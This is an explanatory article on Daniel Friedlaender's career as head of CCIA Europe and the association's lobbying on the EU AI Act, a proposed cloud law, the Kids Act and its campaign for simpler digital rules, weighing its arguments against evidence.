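# Daniel Friedlaender and CCIA Europe's lobbying on EU technology law

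## Friedlaender's career and the association he leads

Daniel Friedlaender is a lobbyist who has led CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), since September 2023. CCIA is a US-based trade association of technology companies whose members include Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. CCIA Europe lobbies the institutions that write and apply European Union law on their behalf. As its head, Friedlaender speaks on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which places duties on companies that build or use AI systems and matters greatly to CCIA's members.

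The office's AI specialist is Friedlaender's colleague Boniface de Champris, and much of what circulates as CCIA's view of the AI Act comes from de Champris or from unsigned text. CCIA's press releases separate their unsigned paragraphs from quotations with a line stating to whom the next quotation "can be attributed". Only the words published under Friedlaender's name are evidence of what he himself has argued.

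### From Canadian politics to Sky

Friedlaender, a Swiss and Canadian national, has worked in public affairs for more than 20 years. According to his official CCIA biography, *Daniel Friedlaender*, he began as a political staffer in Canada, then moved to Europe, where he worked in strategic communications and later represented the global recording industry. He holds a master's degree in European political and administrative studies from the College of Europe, a postgraduate school that many EU officials and lobbyists attended, and an executive MBA from Imperial College. The biography gives no dates or employers for the years before 2016.

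In 2016 the pay-television group Sky, which later became part of the American company Comcast, hired Friedlaender to open and lead its Brussels office. A profile from his time there, the International Institute of Communications' *Daniel Friedlaender*, lists Sky's activities as programme-making, distribution, news, sport, internet access, mobile service and device manufacturing. A company with such a mix of businesses can be on either side of a dispute between content owners and the companies that carry their content. Friedlaender also sat on the board of the Association of Commercial Television, a trade body for broadcasters.

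On 10 May 2022 a group of streaming companies launched the European VoD Coalition (for "video on demand") in Brussels, with Friedlaender as chair. MIA Market lists Netflix, Sky, Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery and NBC Universal among the members, along with much smaller services such as FilmDoo and UniversCiné Belgium. In a statement published in Digital TV Europe's *Streamers including Netflix, Sky and Warner Bros Discovery form European VOD coalition* (2022), he argued that creators had more partners to choose from than ever before. In the version in Mediavision's *European VOD Coalition has officialy been inaugurated*, he also said this was the time to encourage companies' investment in the region, "not to over-regulate". Sixteen months before he joined CCIA, he was already making the argument he is now known for.

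### What he said on taking the job

CCIA announced Friedlaender's appointment on 20 September 2023. He came from European media. Christian Borggreen had led the Brussels office before him. According to Bruegel's *Christian Borggreen*, Borggreen handled digital advocacy for the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, then advised the US Mission to the EU on digital policy before joining CCIA in 2014.

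In his first statement, quoted by CCIA (2023), Friedlaender said that recent years had brought "a plethora of new EU digital and tech rules" and that Europeans now needed "to see tangible benefits". He said he knew from his background in heavily regulated sectors that rules should not work as "an extra layer of red tape or as protectionist measures". He proposed building coalitions with other business sectors and with civil society, and looking at what EU policies do in practice.

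The statement is short and names no law, not even the AI Act, which was then in its last months of negotiation. Any European manufacturer could share the complaint about red tape, but the remark about protectionism is more pointed coming from someone whose association's largest members are American. The promise of coalitions was also practical, since a demand for lighter rules has more influence in Brussels when European firms make it too. CCIA Europe later used this approach in its campaign for simpler rules. Its *Tech Founders Warn EU Digital Rulebook Is Slowing Innovation at Amsterdam Event* (2026), for instance, describes a gathering of start-up founders.

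Friedlaender has worked for two industries that have differed over copyright, but his biographies do not set out what he worked on for the recording industry, so it is unclear whether he once argued the opposite of what he argues now. CCIA has long defended exceptions to copyright. In 2007 it published its first study on the economic value of "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, and in 2012 it joined the protest against SOPA and PIPA, two US anti-piracy bills that record companies supported.

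### The association

Seven chief executives of technology companies founded CCIA in 1972, before most of its famous members existed. It moved from California to Washington in 1975 and still has its main office there. Much of its early work opposed dominant firms. CCIA's published chronology includes a white paper on IBM's conduct in the mainframe market in 1973–74, and contacts with regulators before a US judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its monopoly in operating systems.

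CCIA's members now include some of the dominant technology firms. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta as members. It also counts CCIA among the organisations whose work supported those companies' case against the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on the largest online platforms. As of December 2025, the membership also included Cloudflare, eBay, Intel, Samsung, Uber and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Several members compete with one another, and a position paper has to be acceptable to most of them.

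The association's stated purpose has changed less than its membership. CCIA describes itself as a not-for-profit that champions "open markets, open systems, and open networks", and says its members together employ more than 1.6 million people and spend over $100 billion on research. It lobbies in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, publishes economic studies, and goes to court against American laws it considers unconstitutional or harmful to innovation.

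CCIA dates its Brussels office to 2009, though some accounts give 2010. It was active in Europe before that, and claims to have played a leading part in defeating an EU directive on software patents. In describing its European aims, CCIA accepts that regulation is sometimes the answer but says industry action "can be faster and more effective". This position is milder than opposing regulation in principle, but what it means in practice depends almost entirely on which cases are judged to need regulation.

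The Brussels team is small for the number of laws it tracks. CCIA lists eleven people there: Friedlaender, a deputy who is also head of policy, an AI policy lead, a senior policy manager, four policy managers, a junior policy associate and two people in communications.

De Champris joined CCIA Europe in 2023 from a public affairs agency, according to Lexxion's *Boniface de Champris*, and had earlier gained experience on the World Trade Organization team of the Commission's Legal Service. Like Friedlaender, he studied at the College of Europe. He was promoted to AI Policy Lead in February 2026 and has played a central part in the office's work on implementing the AI Act and its codes of practice, according to Advanced Television's *CCIA Brussels team makes hires and promotions* (2026).

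Among other staff, Charlotte Dantin covers copyright and audiovisual policy, Mitchell Rutledge covers security, and Leonardo Veneziani covers sustainability, payments and the platform economy. Three more recruits followed in September 2026: Albane Vannier for consumer protection and online safety, Alessia Loi for connectivity, and Beatriz Tomé Rodríguez for communications (Peters, 2026, *CCIA Europe Strengthens Brussels Team with Three New Appointments*).

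### What the industry spends on lobbying

Organisations that lobby the EU declare their spending and staff in the Transparency Register, a public database that the EU institutions run. LobbyFacts, a site that archives the register, has an old entry for the association titled *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*. For 2018, CCIA declared between €400,000 and €499,999 and the equivalent of four full-time lobbyists. Those figures date from five years before Friedlaender arrived and are no guide to the present budget. The office has evidently grown since, although the eleven posts on its staff list are not directly comparable with the 2018 staff figure, which measures time spent on lobbying.

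The usual figures for the industry as a whole come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, campaign groups that want stricter lobbying rules. They publish two totals, which are easy to confuse.

Lobbying spending by all digital industry registrants rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). TechCentral.ie (2025) reported that the 2025 total covered 733 registrants. Meta spent the most, €10 million, ahead of Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). The number of full-time technology lobbyists also rose, from 699 in 2023 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

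The other total comes from a league table that covers all sectors but includes only those declaring at least €1 million. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025) found 162 such companies and associations, spending at least €343 million between them. Technology accounted for €67 million of that, according to Proto Thema. The next edition, LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), listed 173 registrants spending €381.75 million. The 23 biggest technology spenders declared €73 million, more than any other sector and 57.8% more than in 2020.

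Spending on technology lobbying did not halve between 2025 and 2026, although the figures for those years are €151 million and €73 million. The 2026 figure leaves out hundreds of smaller registrants, and the earlier figure to compare it with is €67 million.

Both totals are minimums, because registrants declare a range rather than an exact amount. For the 2026 table, the two groups used the lower end of each range, so a declaration of €500,000 to €599,999 counts as €500,000. They did the same for the €151 million, according to the news article *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. CCIA's 2018 declaration, for example, would add €400,000 under the broad method but would not appear in the league table.

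The accuracy of the declarations also depends on the people who fill them in. LobbyControl stresses under-reporting, citing organisations with several lobbyists and implausibly small budgets. But the corrections that followed the two groups' complaint about the 2025 data mostly lowered the figures. They added €2.45 million and cut €23.1 million, and entries worth a further €22.2 million disappeared altogether. For the 2026 table, the groups themselves removed 16 registrants whose figures looked too high. The upward trend among well-known technology companies seems reliable, since each of them files a declaration every year, but the exact level of spending is less certain.

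Neither total measures what the spending achieved. LobbyControl argues that the Commission's 2025 proposals to amend EU digital law closely follow the demands of large technology companies and of associations including CCIA. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *CCIA did not respond*, CCIA declined to comment on two reports about its lobbying.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for a law like the AI Act. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, each work out their own amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in closed talks known as trilogues to settle a common text. A "political deal" means that the negotiators have agreed. The law must still pass a vote in Parliament and another in the Council, where it normally needs the support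 of at least 15 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

This gives lobbyists several groups of people to approach, some of them far from Brussels. National governments vote in the Council and take turns chairing it for six months each; Ireland has the chair in the second half of 2026. *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* on Lobbying.ie, the Irish lobbying register, records a meeting with James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament, about the proposed changes to the AI Act and the deadlines for businesses. It also records meetings with officials of the Department of Environment, Climate and Communications on telecoms rules, data centres and replaceable batteries.

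The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and they reached a political deal that December. Friedlaender therefore arrived when negotiations were well advanced. Most of his work on the Act has come after the deal, first on the guidance and standards that spell out what the law means in practice, and then on the attempt to amend it.

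### The AI Act as lawmakers passed it

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Other systems only have to be transparent, so a chatbot's users must be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labeled. Most everyday software, such as spam filters, has no special obligations.

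The law places the heaviest burden on high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed field, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, border control or policing, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. A system in a listed field is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is adequately accurate and secure.

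The law states these duties in general terms and leaves the details, such as what counts as "adequate", to technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has published the reference to a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them must work out for itself what the law requires and bear the risk of being wrong. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, but the date on which the duties would begin did not change.

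General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Their providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises compliance. Providers can use a voluntary GPAI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

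Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but that date started only the countdown. Under the original timetable the duties arrived in stages:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they use |
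| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models; most rules on supervision and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed fields; most transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products; GPAI duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |

The law itself sets these dates. The Commission can issue guidance on its own, but to move a deadline it has to propose an amending law, which Parliament and the Council must then approve.

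## Cloud, child safety and the campaign for simpler rules

In 2026, besides its work on the AI Act, CCIA Europe opposed a law on cloud computing, criticised a plan to limit children's use of online services, and ran a public campaign to simplify EU digital rules. Friedlaender put his name to statements on all three, which show how he argues when de Champris is not the one speaking.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

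Cloud customers rent computing power and storage from a provider's data centres instead of running their own machines. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission worries that foreign law can oblige these companies to hand over European data, and that a foreign government could decide to interrupt a service. Its proposal of 3 June 2026, known as CADA, would speed up data centre permits, with the aim of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years. CCIA objects to the proposal's limits on which cloud providers public bodies may use.

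The limits work through four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, sets out the main conditions:

| Level | Main requirements | Providers under non-EU control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Allowed, if they guarantee that they need not report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities |
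| 2 | All staff and equipment behind the service in the EU; an EU cloud security certificate | Allowed, if they have measures that block foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | Allowed only from countries that the Commission has recognised as "associated" |
| 4 | EU ownership, and effective control over all software components | Excluded |

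Providers would assess themselves for level 1 and need an independent audit for the higher levels. Within a year of the law's entry into force, each member state would have to list the public activities that matter to public order, in fields such as energy, health care, policing and defence, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. All other public bodies would need level 1. A body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months. It could still buy an unrecognised service if no reasonable alternative existed or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

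CCIA members Amazon and Google have data centres in Europe, but American parent companies control them, so they could reach level 2 at most unless the United States became an associated country. Among other conditions, the United States would have to keep its market and public contracts open to EU cloud companies. It also could not have any law that can force a provider to disrupt a service or apply sanctions, apart from measures that are lawful under EU or national law. American companies have to apply US sanctions, so the United States would probably not qualify.

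In CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), Friedlaender called the proposed act "a direct recipe for fragmented discrimination across Europe in 27 different ways". He said the Commission was "effectively giving national capitals carte blanche" to shut out foreign vendors, and that the proposal could affect thousands of private companies, "from banks to energy companies". The unsigned text goes further, calling it "progressive market shutdown".

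Levels 3 and 4 do exclude companies because of who controls them, however secure their services are, so "discriminatory" is a fair word whether or not the discrimination is justified. Inside Global Tech also expects governments to choose different levels for similar activities. But "carte blanche" is too strong, because the Commission would write the method for the national assessments and could overrule a government whose choice it found inappropriate. CCIA's unsigned claim that no international provider could satisfy the framework is wrong for level 1 and, on paper, for level 2, though an American company may struggle to show that US sanctions cannot affect its service. CCIA also claims, without explaining why, that the EU itself would fail the test for associated countries, but the exception for measures lawful under EU law seems to cover the EU's own sanctions.

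Friedlaender's word "potentially" matters for private companies, because the proposal lets banks and energy companies carry out similar assessments but does not require them to. The Commission could later make assessments and protective measures compulsory through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block within two months but cannot rewrite. Friedlaender's colleague Mitchell Rutledge asked for "full legislative scrutiny" of any such extension, which looks like one of the more reasonable requests in the release.

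CCIA's main request is less clear. In the unsigned text, CCIA calls on lawmakers to abandon the proposal, while Rutledge asks them to "fundamentally revisit" it and replace exclusions based on origin with technical security criteria that an auditor can verify. CCIA has also published a brief whose title begins "Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work", which suggests it expects to negotiate amendments.

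The Commission's best answer to the case for technical criteria is that a provider with excellent security can still receive an order from its own government. A cybersecurity certificate does not change which courts the parent company must obey. CCIA could reply that level 2 already requires protection against foreign orders. Most of the dispute depends on whether those protections work, which neither side has settled. If they do, it is hard to see why a government would need level 3 for anything except its most sensitive data, but if they don't, Rutledge's technical criteria would not be enough either.

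When EU digital ministers met in Ireland, CCIA also promoted a study that put the cost of CADA at €115 billion, six times the Commission's estimate. Any such estimate depends heavily on how many services governments would assign to the upper levels, which no government has yet decided. Opinion outside CCIA is divided on how severe the proposal is. *Beyond the headlines* (2026), by the public affairs consultancy FleishmanHillard, contrasts the "market shutdown" charge with a Euractiv article that found the provisions "keen to keep Americans on side".

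### The Kids Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed EU-wide limits on what minors can do online, known as the Kids Act. The proposal would bar children under 13 from social media. Those aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited account, set up through a parent's account, with at most an hour of screen time a day. From 15 they could open their own accounts. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), companies would also have to switch off AI companions and chatbots by default for minors, and could not let these tools simulate relationships in ways that create emotional dependency. Games and video-sharing services would have to be "safe by design", with limits on infinite scrolling and on notifications during sleeping hours.

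The strictest procedures would apply to very large online platforms, a category defined in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. These companies would have to prove that their services are safe for children, instead of regulators having to prove that they are not. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that they would submit compliance plans and put new products before an independent auditor. Investigations would have to end within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

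Several of CCIA's largest members would have to redesign products. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, Google runs YouTube and the Gemini chatbot, and Google and Apple run app stores, which would also need age checks.

CCIA mostly argued about privacy rather than defending those products. In its response, CCIA (2026) said it supported effective protections for minors. It said the age rules would require services to sort users into four brackets (under 3, 3 to 13, 13 to 15 and 15 to 18) and verify who is whose parent. A platform that must tell minors from adults must also check the adults, which makes it harder for anyone to use a service anonymously.

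Friedlaender asked how the Commission would avoid creating "an infrastructure that enables age tracking, identity linkability, or surveillance at scale". He said a store of identity credentials and family links would be "an attractive target for cybercriminals". He also objected that the proposal leaves key technical and privacy requirements to later secondary laws, so Parliament and the Council would approve the duty to check ages before knowing how the checks would work.

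The argument suits companies that already hold a lot of data about their users, but people with no stake in those companies share the concern. Agustín Reyna, director of the European Consumer Organisation, said age verification "would raise serious privacy and data protection concerns of its own". Inside Privacy reported that France's Constitutional Council struck down a national ban for under-15s partly because the legislature had not provided the privacy safeguards that age checks require.

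The Commission's answer is an open-source app that it has been developing. Its *EU Age Verification Solution* says the app lets people prove their age "without compromising your browsing privacy", and Xinhua reports that the app need not retain identity documents or biometric data. If it works as described, it would meet much of Friedlaender's objection to age checks, since platforms would not need copies of users' passports. The accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds are a harder problem, because proof that a user is over 18 does not show that they are a particular child's parent. Platforms would need further evidence of that, and the worry about family data is strongest here.

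CCIA's second complaint is about the Kids Act's overlap with the DSA, the AI Act and the EU's audiovisual rules. Friedlaender said the duplication would "ultimately weaken protections for children and consumers", but he did not give an example of two duties that conflict. In its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the European Commission argues that the law would reduce complexity by replacing diverging national rules with a single EU age. Parliament has already asked for a higher age than the Commission did. According to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, members supported a minimum age of 16, with access from 13 if parents consent, and insisted that age checks be accurate and protect minors' privacy. CCIA will therefore probably have more influence over how the age checks work than over whether they are required.

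### The campaign and its founder survey

CCIA Europe runs a public campaign for lighter digital regulation called "Simplify EU Tech Rules. Unlock Innovation." Its website presents each of five priorities under the name of a European inventor, such as Ada Lovelace for AI. The campaign held a conference in Brussels on 3 December 2025, just before national ministers discussed the Digital Omnibus, a Commission package meant to simplify EU digital law. CCIA's *Don’t Let Digital Simplification Stall, EU Member States Warned by Tech Sector* (2025) called the package the EU's "first serious attempt" at simplification and urged governments to strengthen it.

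In the talks on that package, CCIA wants companies to report a cybersecurity incident once, instead of separately under seven sets of rules. It also wants the law to name "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for using personal data to train AI, which would let developers rely on their own need for the data, weighed against people's rights, without asking each person for consent. Single reporting would help almost any company that handles data. The training rule matters most to companies that build large models, such as Google and Meta. The Council had removed that rule from its version by July 2026.

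The campaign's best-known figure comes from a study by DutchBasecamp, a Dutch organisation that supports start-ups, which CCIA presented on 1 July in *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026). According to CCIA, 79% of founders said overlapping rules had a major impact on their business in the previous year. CCIA also reported that 58% had delayed entering another EU market, 45% had paused or cancelled features, and 24% had moved their headquarters or were considering it, mainly because of regulation.

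The study deserves a closer look, because the campaign relies on it to show that European companies, and not only American ones, want change.

DutchBasecamp surveyed 155 founders and senior managers between February and June 2026 and interviewed some people at greater length. It found respondents through its own network, partner organisations and open participation. Founders with a grievance about regulation have more reason to answer such a survey than founders who seldom think about it. The organisers also made their expectations public while the survey was still running, when the event page, I amsterdam's *EU-Nough Tech Rules?*, described founders as constrained by a regulatory landscape that "effectively caps their growth". CCIA acknowledges in its notes, but not in the headline, that the results are not a "population-level estimate" of EU start-ups.

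The 79% reporting a "major impact" seems to include every respondent who reported a material impact of any size. CCIA reports that the other 21% had experienced no *material* impact from EU or national rules, which leaves no room for anyone with a moderate problem. The wording of the question would settle the matter, but CCIA's announcement does not give it. The 79% also cannot be a measure of EU digital law alone, because the 21% refers to national rules as well.

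It is unclear who paid for the study. CCIA says DutchBasecamp conducted it "independently" and launched it in partnership with CCIA Europe, but names no funder. The Next Web's *EU-Nough tech rules?* adds that DutchBasecamp worked with a company called Ogni. Masha Moisseyeva, the study's lead author, is managing director of DutchBasecamp and the founder of Ogni. She was also on the panel for the campaign's next event, which CCIA Europe announced for 29 September at an AI pop-up run by Google in Brussels, with Friedlaender as moderator (programme in CCIA Europe's *Europe’s Next Tech Chapter*, 2026). These ties are closer than "independently" suggests, though they don't make the study's answers false.

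More narrowly, the survey shows that 155 people who run or help run technology companies described real costs, and that many blamed differences between countries. More than half had avoided an EU country over regulatory concerns. Electron Libre's *For tech startups, the European Single Market remains largely a fiction* concluded that fragmentation troubled the founders more than the level of regulation. Moisseyeva likewise said that founders "are not asking the EU to lower its standards". Founders who want one set of rules instead of 27 do not necessarily want looser rules on AI training.

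Friedlaender used the results to press Parliament and the Council. He called the Commission's simplification proposals "only the bare minimum" and accused lawmakers of "weakening, rejecting, or delaying even the most basic fixes". He also said that Europe's innovators' "patience is running out". The survey asked companies what rules cost them, but it did not include the people whose data or safety the rules protect. Defenders of the existing rules can argue that it therefore leaves out the benefits, and that a law can be worth having even if it is expensive for a start-up.

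### Other files and the Irish meetings

Friedlaender's colleagues do most of the public speaking on the remaining files, which are more technical. A 3% levy on the revenue of large digital companies, which the Commission first proposed in 2018, would fall mainly on the kind of firms CCIA represents. In CCIA's *Public Procurement Act* (2026), Rutledge objected that the September proposal on public procurement would let authorities exclude suppliers because of their "passport or market position", and he questioned whether it fits the EU's World Trade Organization commitments. CCIA also opposes parts of the proposed Digital Networks Act that would extend telecoms duties to private networks and to the systems that deliver online content. It fears that these could lead to "network fees", payments from content companies to telecoms operators. CCIA argues that the EU's first rating scheme for data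 centres overlooks "engineering and geographic realities", and that the Digital Markets Act can make phones less secure by opening them up to competitors.

The office raises these subjects together in national capitals. Its Irish meeting with James Geoghegan about the AI Act also covered online safety and the protection of young people, according to Lobbying.ie. The same return lists the separate talks with officials on telecoms and data centres, but it records only topics, so it doesn't show what CCIA asked for or whether anyone agreed. In October 2026, a CCIA delegation went to Vilnius with 13 recommendations for Lithuania, the next country to chair the Council, which takes over in January 2027. CCIA's *Lithuania Encouraged to Resist Tech Protectionism and Deliver on EU Simplification* (2026) covers cloud, procurement, telecoms and AI together, and quotes Friedlaender's deputy, Alexandre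 Roure.

### Arguments that recur

In his first statement in the job, Friedlaender complained about red tape and protectionism, and both complaints are still central to CCIA's lobbying on the 2026 files. The argument against protectionism is the more consistent of the two. On cloud and procurement, CCIA wants authorities to judge suppliers by their products, not their nationality. This would plainly benefit its American members, but the same principle could apply to any supplier.

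CCIA's case against red tape is less consistent, and it seems to value simpler rules most when they are also lighter. It objects when 27 governments each apply rules in their own way. CADA and the Kids Act are both partly attempts to set common rules, but CCIA opposes the common rules they propose. It also asks lawmakers to leave copyright law alone, and says the existing exceptions for text and data mining, which allow some copying for automated analysis, already strike the right balance for AI training.

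CCIA also often accepts a policy's aim and disputes the method. Friedlaender says "children deserve a safe internet", and Rutledge calls the goal of tripling data centre capacity "the right one". CCIA then points to what the Commission has not yet worked out, such as how a platform would verify a parent. This is often its most useful contribution, because officials have to answer such questions sooner or later. Raising them also favours delay, since a company can always say it needs the details before the duty begins. CCIA makes this argument about the missing guidance and standards under the AI Act.

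## The AI Act from the 2023 deal to the call for a pause

Friedlaender first intervened on the AI Act on 19 October 2023, a month after CCIA announced his appointment. He signed a letter to the Spanish officials and members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the final text. The letter concerned whether the law should have special rules for the most powerful models at all. The negotiators were considering extra duties for the largest "foundation models", then the term for models that other companies build products on.

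In the letter, CCIA Europe's *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), he argued against "asymmetric" obligations, which single out a few providers or models. He thought the danger depends on how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses, as the Commission had first proposed. He called thresholds based on computing power or user numbers arbitrary, and said they would put a "glass ceiling" over European companies that wanted to grow. He also noted that the negotiators had only weeks to decide where to draw the line for AI. Lawmakers had debated for 18 months which platforms should face the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, and several governments now thought the 
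line they chose left out risky services.

CCIA Europe (2023) had already taken this position in July, before Friedlaender arrived, when it asked lawmakers to focus on high-risk uses instead of particular technologies.

His letter does not distinguish between the size of the company, the number of users and the computing power used in training. His claim that there is "no evidence of any correlation" between risk and the size of providers concerns only company size. A computing threshold applies to any model above it, even one trained by a start-up. He also wrote that there were "clear examples" of small models with as much impact as large ones, but gave none. The argument for regulating AI by how it is used works well for hiring software, because the employer decides what to do with it. It works less well for a model that could help someone write malicious code, because the developer can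 test for that once, before release, while most of the companies that build on the model cannot.

He was on firmer ground in warning that any such line would age quickly. The negotiators drew one anyway, based on computing power.

### The deal of December 2023

Negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023, less than three months after Friedlaender's appointment. The next day, in CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), he said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality" and warned that this could be disastrous for Europe's economy. He added that the damage could reach well beyond the AI sector and that important technical work on the details was only beginning.

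He did not say which provisions would cause the damage, but in the unsigned text CCIA objected to "stringent obligations" on developers of cutting-edge technology, strict requirements for some low-risk systems, and the outright bans. It warned of an "exodus" of European AI companies and talent, but did not estimate how many might leave. In a separate quotation, De Champris said the Act might end up "chasing away the European champions" that the EU wanted.

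CCIA also acknowledged "a number of welcome improvements". The only one it named would let developers show that a system in a listed field does not pose a high risk. This was a gain for industry, since the Commission's original draft had no such exemption, and it addressed part of CCIA's complaint about low-risk systems.

At least one association of small European AI firms took a different view. In *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, a Fortune article, Meyer (2023) reported CCIA's warning alongside a comment by Jeannette Gorzala, vice president of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs. She had told the news site Sifted that the provisions for smaller players would "fortify and empower the European AI startup ecosystem". These included "regulatory sandboxes", in which start-ups can test a system under real conditions before releasing it. Her comment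 weakens the claim that European companies in general would want to leave, but it doesn't refute CCIA's objection to the rules for large models, because a law can help small firms while burdening big ones.

Consumer and civil rights groups thought the deal was too weak. The European Consumer Organisation told Fortune that it left virtual assistants "basically unregulated", while European Digital Rights objected to exemptions for police and migration authorities.

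Friedlaender's complaint about speed has held up better than the forecast of an exodus. Meyer points out that the negotiators had a reason to hurry, because European elections were due in 2024. But Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said that Voss and others had warned during the trilogues that the deadlines were too short for companies and regulators. In *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Andrews reports Zenner's frustration that the same problem was now being used to argue for delay.

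The member states' diplomats endorsed the final wording of the AI Act on 2 February 2024. In a statement from CCIA Europe (2024) that day, de Champris said that many of the rules "remain unclear". CCIA's case for a pause developed from that complaint.

### The call to stop the clock

By June 2025 the Act's bans were in force and the duties for GPAI models were about to begin. On 26 June, as EU heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA asked them to "stop the clock" by postponing the dates when further parts of the law would apply. In the press release, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), Friedlaender said that "Europe cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake" and that, with critical parts of the Act still missing, "we need a pause to get the Act right".

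CCIA argues that the guidance and standards explaining the duties are late, and that companies cannot comply properly with rules that nobody has finished explaining. It concludes that the dates should be pushed back until the guidance and standards are available and companies have had time to apply them.

CCIA had made the case at more length earlier that month, in an unsigned response to a Commission consultation (CCIA Europe, 2025). It asked for more time for the GPAI rules because the code of practice, the guidelines and a template for summarising training data were all missing. Separately, it asked to postpone other requirements "in particular where standards are unavailable or delayed". In its press release of 26 June, CCIA blurred the two requests by calling for a pause in the GPAI rules and justifying it by the lack of standards. The technical standards in preparation were for high-risk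 systems, so the argument needs testing separately for each set of rules.

**High-risk systems.** CCIA's first premise was true, and later events strengthened it. The standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline. According to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the Commission then gave them until August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were to begin, and they expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of that year. In October 2025 the bodies set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming for the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). After a standard is published, the Commission must still review it and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies can rely on it.

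The standards are voluntary, so "cannot comply" is too strong, but complying without them is expensive. If a company follows a listed standard, the authorities must prove that its system breaks the law. Otherwise, the company has to build its own case that the system complies. Existing international standards are not a substitute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not match the quality management system that the Act requires. CCIA therefore had a good case for more time on high-risk systems.

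The case for an open-ended pause is less clear. CCIA asked for a pause "as long as necessary standards remain unavailable or delayed", which would make the law's start date depend on a committee that works by consensus and includes the companies the law will bind. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, told MLex that some people said "if we make the date of enforcement conditional, it will never happen". Others told him that a short fixed delay, such as six months, would change nothing. Other remedies left the dates unchanged. A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might offer temporary guidance in place of the late standards, and CCIA itself suggested that authorities let companies correct honest mistakes before fining them.

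Delaying the Act also leaves people screened by software for jobs or loans without the new protections in the meantime. CCIA considered only the harm of going ahead. Both its unsigned text and de Champris cited the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030, but neither estimated how much of it the Act's timetable put at risk.

CCIA's premise was also true for GPAI models, but only for a few more weeks. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The final code came out on 10 July, and guidelines on which companies the rules cover followed about a week later. The template for the training-data summary appeared on 24 July, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), nine days before the duties began.

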